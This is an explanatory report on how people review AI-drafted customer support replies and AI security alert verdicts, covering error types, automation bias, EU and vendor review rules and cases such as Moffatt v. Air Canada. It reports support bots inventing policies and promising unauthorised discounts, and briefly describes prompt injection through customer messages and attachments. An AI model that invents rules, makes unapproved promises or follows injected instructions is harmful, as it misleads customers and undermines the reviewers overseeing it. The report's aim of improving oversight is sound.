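# Human review of AI-drafted customer support replies and AI security alert triage

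## The two review tasks and the terms they need

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, before or after it takes effect. Companies use it, because of a legal duty or by choice, in two kinds of routine work. In customer support, a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text from a prompt, drafts replies that an employee checks and sends. In computer security, the same kind of model summarises warnings about possible attacks and often judges whether they are real. In both tasks, a reviewer with little time compares a fluent text with records kept elsewhere and is responsible for the outcome, though the consequences of a mistake are quite different.

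Vendors use "agent" for both support staff and software that carries out tasks by itself. From here on, "agent" means a person who answers customers and "system" means the software, except in product names.

### From ticket to reply

A support case starts as a ticket, the record that holds a customer's message and whatever staff later add to it. When a ticket arrives, the system first searches for material to work from, a step called retrieval. According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, Zendesk's customer-service software looks first to procedures that the business using it has written for that type of case, along with relevant help-centre articles. If neither exists, it uses similar tickets that staff have already solved. The system can also look up account data, such as the status of an order. Retrieval limits how accurate the reply can be, since a model that faithfully repeats an outdated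 article will still be wrong.

The model then writes the draft, an unsent reply. The draft may contain a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a refund period that appears in no policy. Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction, may also affect it. Any customer can attempt this because the customer's message is part of the model's input. An accurate draft can still be unfit to send. For example, if an administrator gives Zendesk's system access to internal articles, their content may appear in replies to customers who don't have access to those articles.

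Some products filter drafts before an agent sees them. In one of Zendesk's modes, the system scores each suggestion on several points, including whether it is based on retrieved material and avoids invented information, and shows only those that score above a threshold. A company can also tag certain tickets so that suggestions appear whatever their score. An agent working on a tagged ticket therefore can't infer anything about a draft's quality from the fact that it appeared.

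The draft appears where the agent would otherwise type. The agent can approve, edit or dismiss it, as Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* explains, and an approved reply goes out under the agent's name. Microsoft's *Write an email with Copilot* instructs staff to review every generated response before sending it. However, an agent can approve a reply without seeing all of its sources or attachments. Zendesk shows the sources behind a suggestion only to staff with the right permission, and only for some types of source. A suggested macro (a stored bundle of text and ticket changes) can include an attachment that the customer receives but the agent cannot preview.

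The agent should look for two kinds of error. An error of commission is something false in a draft or summary, such as a promise of a refund within five days when the policy allows fourteen. A reviewer can find it by checking the text against a record. An error of omission is something important that the text leaves out, such as the condition that the customer must return the item first. Nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, so the agent has to know or look up what belongs there.

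Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, also uses "commission" and "omission" for the operator's mistakes. Commission means acting on a machine's wrong advice, and omission means failing to act because the machine gave no warning. This report uses both words only to describe the text. A reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

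*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb pilot of a version of this workflow that recorded more than the agent's final choice. The pilot involved 40 agents and more than 5,000 cases. The system offered two candidate replies, and the agent marked the better one, recorded whether they adopted it and why, rated the documents behind it, and flagged any knowledge the system had missed. After Airbnb retrained its models on this feedback, the score for factual accuracy and adherence to policy rose from 0.851 to 0.882. If that score is the share of replies that were accurate and followed policy, roughly one in eight still had something wrong.

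Another Airbnb system writes for the employee instead of the customer, providing step-by-step guidance for resolving a case and supporting excerpts from company policy. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026), a script rejected any excerpt that did not appear word for word in the cited article. A second LLM, acting as judge, found the guidance equivalent to a staff-approved version in 131 of 132 real cases. The excerpts alone were enough to reconstruct the procedure in only 110 cases. In the other 22, an employee who wanted to verify the guidance would have had to search further. The script also did not check whether an excerpt applied to the customer in question.

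### From alert to verdict

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work begins with an alert from a detector, which is software that compares activity on computers and networks with rules or known patterns. Alert triage is the first check of that alert, to decide whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which Tier 1 analysts do the triage and Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that Tier 1 escalates. Most alerts turn out to be false, and a large volume of them wears down analysts' attention, which is called alert fatigue.

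Much of triage consists of collecting facts from tools that do not connect with one another. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and then built an LLM system to do the collecting. One of their alerts reported that an internal machine had contacted a server from which attackers were thought to steer infected computers. The system worked through the case as follows:

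1. It pulled the matching traffic logs.
2. It looked up the destination on VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many malware scanners; 17 of 95 flagged the domain.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the machine's internal address.
4. It used that address to identify the device, and then the device's owner.
5. It wrote a report which concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

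The report contains a summary, which recounts the evidence, and a verdict, which is the model's judgement that the alert is harmless or malicious. A reviewer has to check them separately, because every sentence in a summary can be true and the summary can still support the wrong verdict. In an example from Banstola and colleagues, an alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The system relied on the detector's match and on VirusTotal results, judged the alert malicious, and recommended isolating the host and blocking the sender. The analyst told it to examine the actual traffic. The request turned out to be for an ordinary image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, which resembled the name of a database function. The system then changed its verdict to a likely false positive, meaning an alert about harmless activity. The fault in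 the first report was that it omitted the content of the request. The researchers tested their own system on eight tickets and played the analysts themselves, so the case illustrates how a correction happens but not how often.

Commercial systems follow a similar sequence. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes investigations that start automatically by default, take about 60 seconds on average, and end with a verdict, a confidence level and an explanation. The agent first examines the alert's own details and, if they suggest low risk, stops without checking threat databases or reconstructing what ran on the machine. A verdict that an alert is harmless may therefore rest on much less evidence than a verdict that it is malicious, and give an analyst less to read when checking it.

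The meaning of "true positive" also varies between sources. Microsoft's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent applies the term to an alert that the system deems malicious. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead* uses it for a weaker claim, that the evidence warrants further review and action by a person. The serious mistake in triage is a missed attack, a real attack that the system or the analyst judges harmless. In statistical terms, this is a false negative.

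The last step is to close the alert or escalate it. In the university SOC, the analyst did this. Microsoft's system automatically resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. Both arrangements involve human oversight, but the analyst's job differs between them.

### Approval, supervision and audit

In review before release, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. A support agent does this when they read a draft and press "approve", as does an analyst who must confirm a verdict before the alert closes. The reviewer can in principle stop every error, but has to spend time on every item.

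Supervision means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can take over. In Microsoft's system, for example, analysts can filter the queue for incidents the system has handled, open the steps behind a verdict and change the classification, and an administrator can pause the system. No one is required to open any particular closed alert, so the supervisor can prevent harm only by noticing the error in time.

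An auditor examines a sample of finished work. This is too late to prevent the errors in the sample, but it can show how common they are. Audits can also test the reviewers. At Airbnb, human experts and an LLM compared what agents had recorded about a draft with what the agents then sent to the customer. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents could make their notes after the conversation instead of during it. The delay made little difference for most judgements, but the reliability score for missing knowledge fell from 76.5% to 63.9%. This suggests that omissions are harder to reconstruct once the case is over, which limits any audit.

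The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer corrects or stops. A faulty output that passes review and takes effect is an escaped error. If a support agent stops 30 faulty drafts in a month and an audit indicates that another 20 went out, the catch rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Without the audit, a manager couldn't tell from the 30 catches whether the reviewer was excellent or poor. A manager can also place known faults, called seeded errors, among the real work and count how many the reviewer finds.

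One product often combines these roles. In Zendesk's system, a suggested reply waits for approval, while an action that an administrator has approved in advance, such as checking a shipment, runs automatically and is logged. Actions that change data, such as refunds, still need the agent's approval in most cases. Actions that agents regularly accept are among the typical candidates for advance approval. But frequent acceptance is a weak reason to drop the check if agents accept suggestions because of automation bias and not because the suggestions are right.

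Security teams face the same problem when they loosen control step by step. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), written from a vendor's perspective, describes teams that first approve each recommendation, then let the system act within set limits once it has a record of accurate conclusions. That record is reliable only if the teams reviewed the recommendations well. Many teams have already moved past approving every action. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a survey of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a security start-up. It found that 47% of teams had people carry out or approve actions, 23% let the software act within defined boundaries, and 30% claimed high or full autonomy. Strike48 has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figures come from leaders'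 reports rather than observation of analysts' work.

### How errors come to light

Customers have a reason to read the replies they receive, so they can catch some of the errors that reviewers miss. A customer who receives the wrong instructions will often find that they fail, and one who is refused a valid refund may object. The complaint reopens the ticket and exposes the escaped error, though only after it has caused the customer some trouble. But a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to write back, and one who is wrongly told that no refund is due may simply believe it. Complaints therefore give a company only a partial and skewed count of its escaped errors.

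A wrongly closed alert produces no such message. The attacker wants to stay unnoticed, and the people whose data is at risk don't know the alert existed. Unless the attack sets off another alert or does visible damage, nobody may ever look at the closed alert again. This is true whether the system closed it or an analyst approved the closure.

The opposite mistake, flagging harmless activity as malicious, surfaces quickly because an analyst investigates, finds nothing and corrects the record. So the errors analysts see in daily work are mostly the less harmful kind. Ndichu and colleagues stress that the harms are unequal, since a false alarm uses up an analyst's time while the damage from a missed attack has no clear upper limit. They report that systems which filter alerts in production are typically designed to keep the false negative rate below 2%, which means suppressing fewer than 2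 in 100 of the alerts that stem from real attacks.

A team cannot confirm that it meets such a target from its escalated alerts alone. If a system escalates four real attacks and closes a fifth, the actual false negative rate is 20%, but the team's records show four attacks, all detected. Someone has to recheck alerts that the system or a colleague has already declared harmless to find the fifth.

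## Who requires human review, and for what reasons

A company may have people check AI output because of a law, a model developer's terms, a product's instructions, voluntary advice or its own policy. A regulator can fine a company that breaks the law, and a model developer can cut off a customer that breaks its terms, but nobody enforces voluntary advice. The binding rules mostly cover decisions about people's credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters. They do not cover most everyday support replies and alert verdicts, so a company that wants a person to check those usually has to make its own rule.

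### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act expressly requires human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are in this category. The provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, share the duty.

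The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
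- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article requires a check of every result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, effective supervision could in principle be enough, without a person approving each output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

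These duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as a safety component in a machine, the date is 2 August 2028.

The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Neither customer support nor network security is a separate area. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in 2026, classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. If that matches none of the uses in the annex, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III. A tool that drafts replies about late parcels is therefore not high-risk under the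 annex.

A support tool can fall into the high-risk category if it helps decide what a customer gets. Laux and Ruschemeier name credit scoring as one of the annex's uses, so a bank's system that assessed a customer's creditworthiness during a support chat could count as high-risk. Classification depends on the use rather than the industry, so an insurer has to compare its system with the exact uses in the annex. The same applies to a SOC at a power company, since critical infrastructure is on the list. Under the draft guidelines, several systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the high-risk classification.

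According to Arthur Cox's summary of the guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. A bank that has an employee approve every credit recommendation is still subject to the duties for high-risk systems, and the employee's review meets one of them. The guidelines are a draft, and the Commission may revise them.

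Article 6(3) of the Act also lets a provider exempt a system with an Annex III use from the high-risk category if the provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. One ground covers a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exception because a tool that only "supports" a decision can still sway it through automation bias, and no authority checks the provider's conclusion before the product goes on sale. The duty to keep users aware of automation bias no longer applies to an exempted system.

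### What a duty of awareness can achieve

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to display a notice, such as an interface warning that people tend to trust AI too much. They argue that a notice is not enough, because the article requires effective oversight, and a provider cannot know whether oversight is effective if it never checks whether the warning worked.

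The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets the workload, training and working conditions. Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read a matching duty into the deployer's obligation to choose competent and well-supported overseers, but the text does not settle the point. A company could also read the word "aware" as leaving out one of the more useful measures, because halving a reviewer's queue might reduce automation bias without making the reviewer more aware of it.

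Enforcement would be difficult because a single wrong approval does not prove automation bias. The reviewer may have misunderstood the policy. Proof usually requires many decisions, and repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. For example, a log showing that a support agent approved thirty long replies in four minutes would be evidence of automation bias.

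An expert also needs to know what the right decision was, and people may disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider treats a selection as unfair if the rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A reviewer who looks at the whole process may still judge it fair, and nobody can then say with confidence that the reviewer relied too much on the system. Support replies are often easier to judge, because the company can compare them with a written policy and an account record. Alert verdicts fall between these two cases, as the evidence may never show whether an attack took place.

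Because the Act names only this bias, providers could also design systems that encourage reviewers to reject good output. The extra errors would harm the deployer and the people whose cases were wrongly decided. In a SOC, analysts who overrode every "harmless" verdict would bring back the volume of alerts that the system was meant to reduce.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. They think the best measure might be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, but they expect legislators to be reluctant to impose the cost. They make a legal argument and do not test whether warnings change behaviour. Their argument does show that a company could comply with the narrowest reading of Article 14 without learning what share of errors its reviewers catch.

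### Review and the right to reach a person

A duty to review applies whether or not the customer asks for a review, and the customer may never learn that one took place. A right to reach a person lets the customer ask for one, usually after an automated answer or decision has gone wrong. A company can have either without the other. Its agents might approve every draft while customers have no way to appeal, or its chatbot might give a dozen unchecked answers before offering a transfer to an agent.

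The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to the second idea. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A nominal reviewer may not satisfy it. In the *SCHUFA* case, which concerned credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the automated score had been decisive for the loan, even if an employee could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could fulfil the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. For a support team that handles credit limits, it therefore matters how often agents depart from the AI's recommendation and why.

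The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported in 2023 that poor access to timely human help was a recurring problem with banks' chatbots. It also listed wrong answers and failures to recognise a dispute among the problems. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the CFPB stated that the report created no obligations.

### What model developers require

A business that builds on another company's model must accept that company's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also binds businesses that use its model through another vendor's product. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, the current version takes effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic can warn, restrict or suspend customers who break the policy.

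The policy requires human review in eleven areas, among them credit, insurance, housing, employment, and medical and legal advice. In these areas a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer also "remains responsible" for whether the result is accurate and appropriate. The company must tell the individual concerned that it used AI.

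Anthropic makes several exceptions, and they matter for support teams because they separate deciding a case from explaining it. The policy would treat some typical outputs roughly as follows:

| Output | Must a person review it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reply about a shop's return period | No | Not one of the listed areas |
| Refusal of an insurance claim on the model's recommendation | Yes | Decides the outcome of a claim |
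| Payment of the claim in full | No, where the law permits | Wholly favourable to the customer |
| Payment of part of the claim | Yes | Not wholly favourable |
| Explanation of a refusal that a qualified employee has already decided | No | Explains an existing decision |
| Verdict that a security alert is harmless | No | Not one of the listed areas |

A security verdict could still fall under a listed area, depending on how a company uses it. If an employer disciplined someone because a model judged that they were stealing files, the rules on employment would probably apply.

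Another exception covers internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. A claims handler can therefore decide a case from a model's summary, and the policy does not require them to check it against the file. If the summary omits a document that favours the customer, the handler can still get the decision wrong despite making it personally.

In an earlier update to these rules, Anthropic required review only for output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses the model for a recommendation in a listed area.

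The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include credit, insurance, employment and critical infrastructure. The rule covers any step, expressly including transactions and submissions, that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. OpenAI gives much less detail than Anthropic about the review itself, and sets no general requirement for the reviewer's qualifications or what they must examine. A system that disconnected machines at a water utility without human review could plausibly break this rule, but one that closed a routine alert at a clothing retailer probably would not.

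The broadest binding requirement is in OpenAI's terms of use, which require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, "including using human review as appropriate". This covers ordinary support replies, but users decide when a person is needed. The same terms prohibit using output about a person for any decision with a legal or material impact on them, such as a credit or insurance decision, whereas the usage policies permit such uses with human review. A business should therefore check whether these terms or a separate services agreement govern its account.

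### Advice, product instructions and company rules

Voluntary guidance often goes further than the binding rules. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* for developers recommends that a person review outputs "wherever possible" before anyone uses them, and calls this especially critical in high-stakes fields and for code. It also recommends that reviewers know the system's limitations and have whatever they need to verify the output, such as easy access to the original notes when the system summarises them. Some products with a review step do not meet this standard. In Zendesk's, for example, a support agent may be unable to see a suggestion's sources.

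Developers do not always recommend that a person check each reply. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for building support software, describes a chatbot that answers customers directly and leaves complex issues to human agents. Anthropic's usage policy requires such a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI by the start of the chat. Customers who know this may want to ask for a person, but disclosure does not ensure that anyone has checked the answer or that a person is available.

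In its product documentation, Microsoft tells staff to check each drafted email but does not tell them to check each alert that its triage agent closes. These product instructions do not show that a law treats the two tasks differently. The volume of alerts better explains the difference than the possible damage, which might call for more caution with alerts than with emails. A team that buys software to reduce its queue gains little if an analyst must still approve every closure.

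PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States, named hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 report. FINRA also told firms to develop procedures for AI agents that might act beyond what the user intended.

Outside the areas described above, a company's own policy determines what needs human review, and it can be stricter than any of the rules in those areas. OpenAI advises people who use ChatGPT at work to put their employer's rules first and to keep a human in the loop for important work. An employer can require approval for every refund, or require an analyst to confirm any verdict about a particular server. It can also drop such a rule whenever the queue grows, because there may be nobody outside the company to object.

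### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company may have to pay for a wrong answer even where no rule requires human review. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee had said whether Moffatt could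 apply after travelling.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, and applied for the reduction within the week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt claimed $880, roughly the difference between the fares.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Later reports have often presented the tribunal's reading as the airline's own words. The airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, and relied on contract terms that it did not submit as evidence.

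The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had proved all five required elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it had been careless, Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, and this had caused a loss. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, less than the claim because the reduced fare would also have carried taxes and charges. Interest of $36.14 and fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

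The decision has limited authority. PYMNTS writes that it established that companies are liable for what their AI systems say, and that courts, regulators and insurers now agree. The analysis on Mondaq is more careful, noting that a Canadian small-claims tribunal does not bind US courts. Whether a customer's reliance was reasonable also depends on details such as how the company presented the chatbot and what warnings it gave. However, the tribunal needed no new law about AI, and a court elsewhere could apply similar principles to similar facts.

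No one had reviewed the chatbot's answer, so the case shows why a company might want review but not whether review works. An agent who knew the fare rules would probably have stopped the answer, but one who trusted the draft might have sent it. Nothing in the tribunal's reasoning suggests that an employee's approval would have helped the airline. The decision doesn't require human review. The airline had to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, which it might have done by correcting the chatbot or restricting it to the text of its policy page. The tribunal did not establish what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case cannot show how often language models make this mistake.

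### Reasons for review, and the problem of blame

Accuracy is the most common reason for these requirements, and the Air Canada answer shows why the timing of the check matters. Moffatt bought the first ticket on the day of the chat, so a correction a week later would have come too late to prevent the purchase, although the airline could still have repaid the money. Some results are harder to undo, such as a message that discloses another customer's data or a closed alert that leaves an attacker inside the network for another month. Companies have a stronger reason to check before release when an outcome is harder to reverse. Anthropic's exception for fully paid insurance claims depends instead on who bears the loss. An overpayment may be just as hard to recover, but the loss falls on the insurer that chose to automate, not on the customer.

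Reviewers may also know something the model does not. The Mondaq analysis gives the example of a bank customer who writes "That transfer was not mine." A chatbot can reply politely and truthfully without passing the message to the team that handles disputes. Under the US rule Regulation E, even a spoken notice of an error in an electronic transfer can start the bank's duty to investigate, if it includes certain details. For billing errors on credit accounts, Regulation Z generally requires a written notice, sent to a particular address within 60 days of the statement. An agent who only checks the draft against the record would find nothing false in it. To prevent the harm, the agent has to recognise that the customer's message may be a notice of an error and send it to the right place.

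The remaining reason is accountability. A named reviewer gives the customer, the manager and the regulator someone who can explain a decision and change it. But the reviewer can also be held responsible for errors they had little chance of catching. Under Anthropic's policy the qualified reviewer is responsible for the result, and a reply that an agent approves in Zendesk goes out under the agent's name. When a wrong reply goes out, the company can blame that agent without fixing causes the agent didn't control, such as an outdated help article, the choice of model or the number of tickets set per hour.

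Legal liability does not shift to the employee so easily. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held the company responsible, and Anthropic's clause is a term of use, which does not settle whom a harmed customer can sue. Blame is more likely to shift inside the company, through appraisals and discipline. Reviewers should still carry some responsibility. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability among the factors that research links to automation bias, so a reviewer who has to justify an approval may check the draft more closely. That can help only if the reviewer has enough time, can see the sources and is free to reject the draft. A record that a reviewer pressed "approve" doesn't show whether any of these conditions were met. A measured catch rate would at least show whether errors were being stopped.

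## Checking a drafted reply to a customer

A language model writes a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, so an agent who only reads the draft will miss most of what can be wrong with it. The agent has to compare it with the policy, the account and the customer's own message. These are the main faults to look for:

| Fault | Record that exposes it | Sign in the draft itself |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | Published policy or internal procedure | Usually none; sometimes a rule with no source |
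| Real policy applied to the wrong case | The policy's conditions, read beside the account | None if the draft omits the conditions |
| Wrong account fact | Order, payment or subscription record | None unless it contradicts the customer's message |
| Unauthorised promise | Limits on what agents may grant | Yes, a commitment such as "we will" or "I have waived" |
| Another customer's data | The account linked to the ticket | Often an unfamiliar name, address or order number |
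| Missed legal request or complaint | The customer's message and the company's rules for passing on such cases | None |
| Unsuitable tone | The customer's message and earlier tickets | Partly, since the wording is visible but its fit depends on the message |
| Text shaped by prompt injection | The full message, its attachments and the retrieved material | Sometimes an odd change of subject or an unexplained concession |

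### Invented and misapplied policies

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them contacted customer support and received a reply signed "Sam", which said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature" (Fisher, *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, 2025). Cursor had no such rule. Sam was a bot, and no person was behind the email, according to Goldman (*A customer support AI went rogue*, 2025).

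The user described the exchange on Reddit, where other customers said they were cancelling. One wrote that they ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. About three hours later, the company answered in the same thread. Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, wrote "We have no such policy" in the statement that PYMNTS quotes. He told users they were free to use several machines and blamed a "front-line AI support bot". He added that the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether the change had caused the problem. Fisher could not say how many subscriptions the company lost.

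An agent reviewing Sam's answer might have approved it because the invented rule resembled a real restriction. In a thread on Cursor's own forum, *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a reply that appears to come from staff confirms that a customer can use Cursor on only one machine at a time, and adds that the company wants to support people who own several. A reply in another thread, *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, warns that simultaneous use may look like abuse but says that using one computer at work and another at home should cause no trouble. An agent who searched for a device limit could have found something similar and taken it as confirmation. But under a limit of one device per subscription, unlike a limit of one device at a time, a customer with two computers has to pay twice.

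The policy might not have explained the logouts anyway. A user in the first thread reported that two recent versions of the program opened more than ten sessions per login, so two windows on the same computer could log each other out. If the user was right, the agent needed the list of known bugs. When a draft presents a customer's problem as intended behaviour, the agent should look for the exact rule behind it. If they cannot find one, they should remove the sentence or ask a colleague.

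A draft can also state a genuine policy correctly but misapply it to the customer, a mistake that Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* describes in chatbots. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days but excludes earphones for hygiene reasons. A draft that offers 30 days to someone who bought earphones will match the first line of the help article. The agent has to read the exceptions and then open the order to see what the customer bought. It helps to ask which facts about the customer would change the answer, such as the product, the date, the country or the type of subscription.

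### Account facts, promises and other people's data

The agent should check a delivery date in a draft against the order record, not against the system's summary of the order, which is also generated text. The system has often looked the date up, but it may have read the wrong order, used an outdated status or made up a date that looks as if it came from the record.

Promises are easier to spot, since they have to appear in the draft. It is harder to know whether the company allows them, because the policy that customers see may not include the limits on an agent's discretion. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small British business whose AI chat reportedly offered a customer 80% off. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000, which the business apparently cancelled. The account rests on a Reddit post from February 2026, so the details are uncertain. A company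 that withdraws a promise may still face a claim, as Air Canada did. An agent should also check any sentence that describes an action as complete, such as "I've removed the fee", against the log of what the system did.

An unfamiliar name or order number in a draft may be another customer's data, or the model may have invented it. The support agent usually can't tell which from the text. In a case from Cursor's forum, *Agent response corrupted*, a user of the coding tool received unrelated code in the middle of an answer, raising concern that it came from someone else's session. Staff looked up the request by its ID and reported that the model had generated all of the text within that user's own request. A support agent may not have access to request logs. They should remove the detail, keep a copy of the original draft and report it, because deleting the text without reporting it could hide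 a leak that affects other tickets.

### Reading the customer's message first

The agent should read the customer's message before the draft, because an accurate draft can still miss a request, as with the bank customer who disputed a transfer. Someone who writes "Please send me everything you hold about me, and where is my parcel?" may be requesting personal data under the GDPR, and a draft that gives only the right delivery date leaves that request unanswered. Terminations and appeals can also fall under legal duties, according to Mondaq. Few agents are lawyers, so the company should give them a short list of subjects to pass on and the name of the team that handles each.

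The right tone also depends on the subject. "Great news!" is the wrong way to open a reply about closing a dead relative's account, though it suits one about an early delivery. Earlier tickets matter too, because a customer who has written three times about the same fault will not welcome a third set of the same instructions, however polite the wording.

The message may also contain text meant for the system. Fisher recalls a mild example in which a frustrated customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how terrible the company was. Any agent would have stopped that reply, but a prompt injection that leads to an ordinary-looking refund is much harder to recognise, especially if the instruction is in an attachment the agent hasn't opened. The agent can still prevent the harm without spotting the trick, because checking the refund against the policy will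 show that it isn't allowed, whether the model invented the entitlement or a customer planted it. If the agent does notice such text, they should report it, since the same person may try again.

### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, illustrates this with legal documents. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case does not exist, but finding a missing binding precedent requires redoing the research. Williams concludes that checking the output cannot catch such omissions even in principle. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, but the reasoning also applies to support replies. An agent can check each statement in a draft and know when they have finished, whereas to notice an omission they first have to work out what the customer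 needed to know.

Support agents have an advantage over lawyers because many tickets follow a written procedure. A return policy with five conditions, for example, gives the agent five things to look for. The procedure helps less when the draft leaves out something that matters only because the customer's situation is unusual.

Some evidence of what drafts leave out comes from medicine. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, examined 201 drafts from a pilot at a large academic medical centre in the American Midwest. The model, based on GPT-3.5, was answering real messages to primary care clinicians, and analysts had already revised its instructions several times. Two physicians judged whether each draft communicated well or badly in areas such as rapport, information and emotion. They found faults in the information in 89 drafts, or 44%, and then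 recorded the kind of fault:

| | General messages | Clerical messages |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts examined | 139 | 62 |
| Drafts with faulty information | 56 | 33 |
| Did not address what the patient needed to know | 34 | 24 |
| Wrong about how the clinic works | 21 | 11 |
| Simply wrong | 11 | 10 |

A draft could have more than one of these faults. The most common, found in 58 of the 89 drafts, was failing to address what the patient needed to know. Some of these drafts were incomplete, but one answered a question about donating a kidney with information about donating blood. An agent who compared that draft with the question would see the mismatch at once.

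The counts of each kind of fault are rough because they include any fault that at least one of the two physicians marked, and the physicians did not settle their disagreements about kinds of fault. They saw only the message and the draft, not the patient's chart, and assumed that the model had correct information. They could notice an unanswered question, but they could not tell if a date was wrong or if the draft left out an important fact from the chart. A reviewer with the full record might have found more faults.

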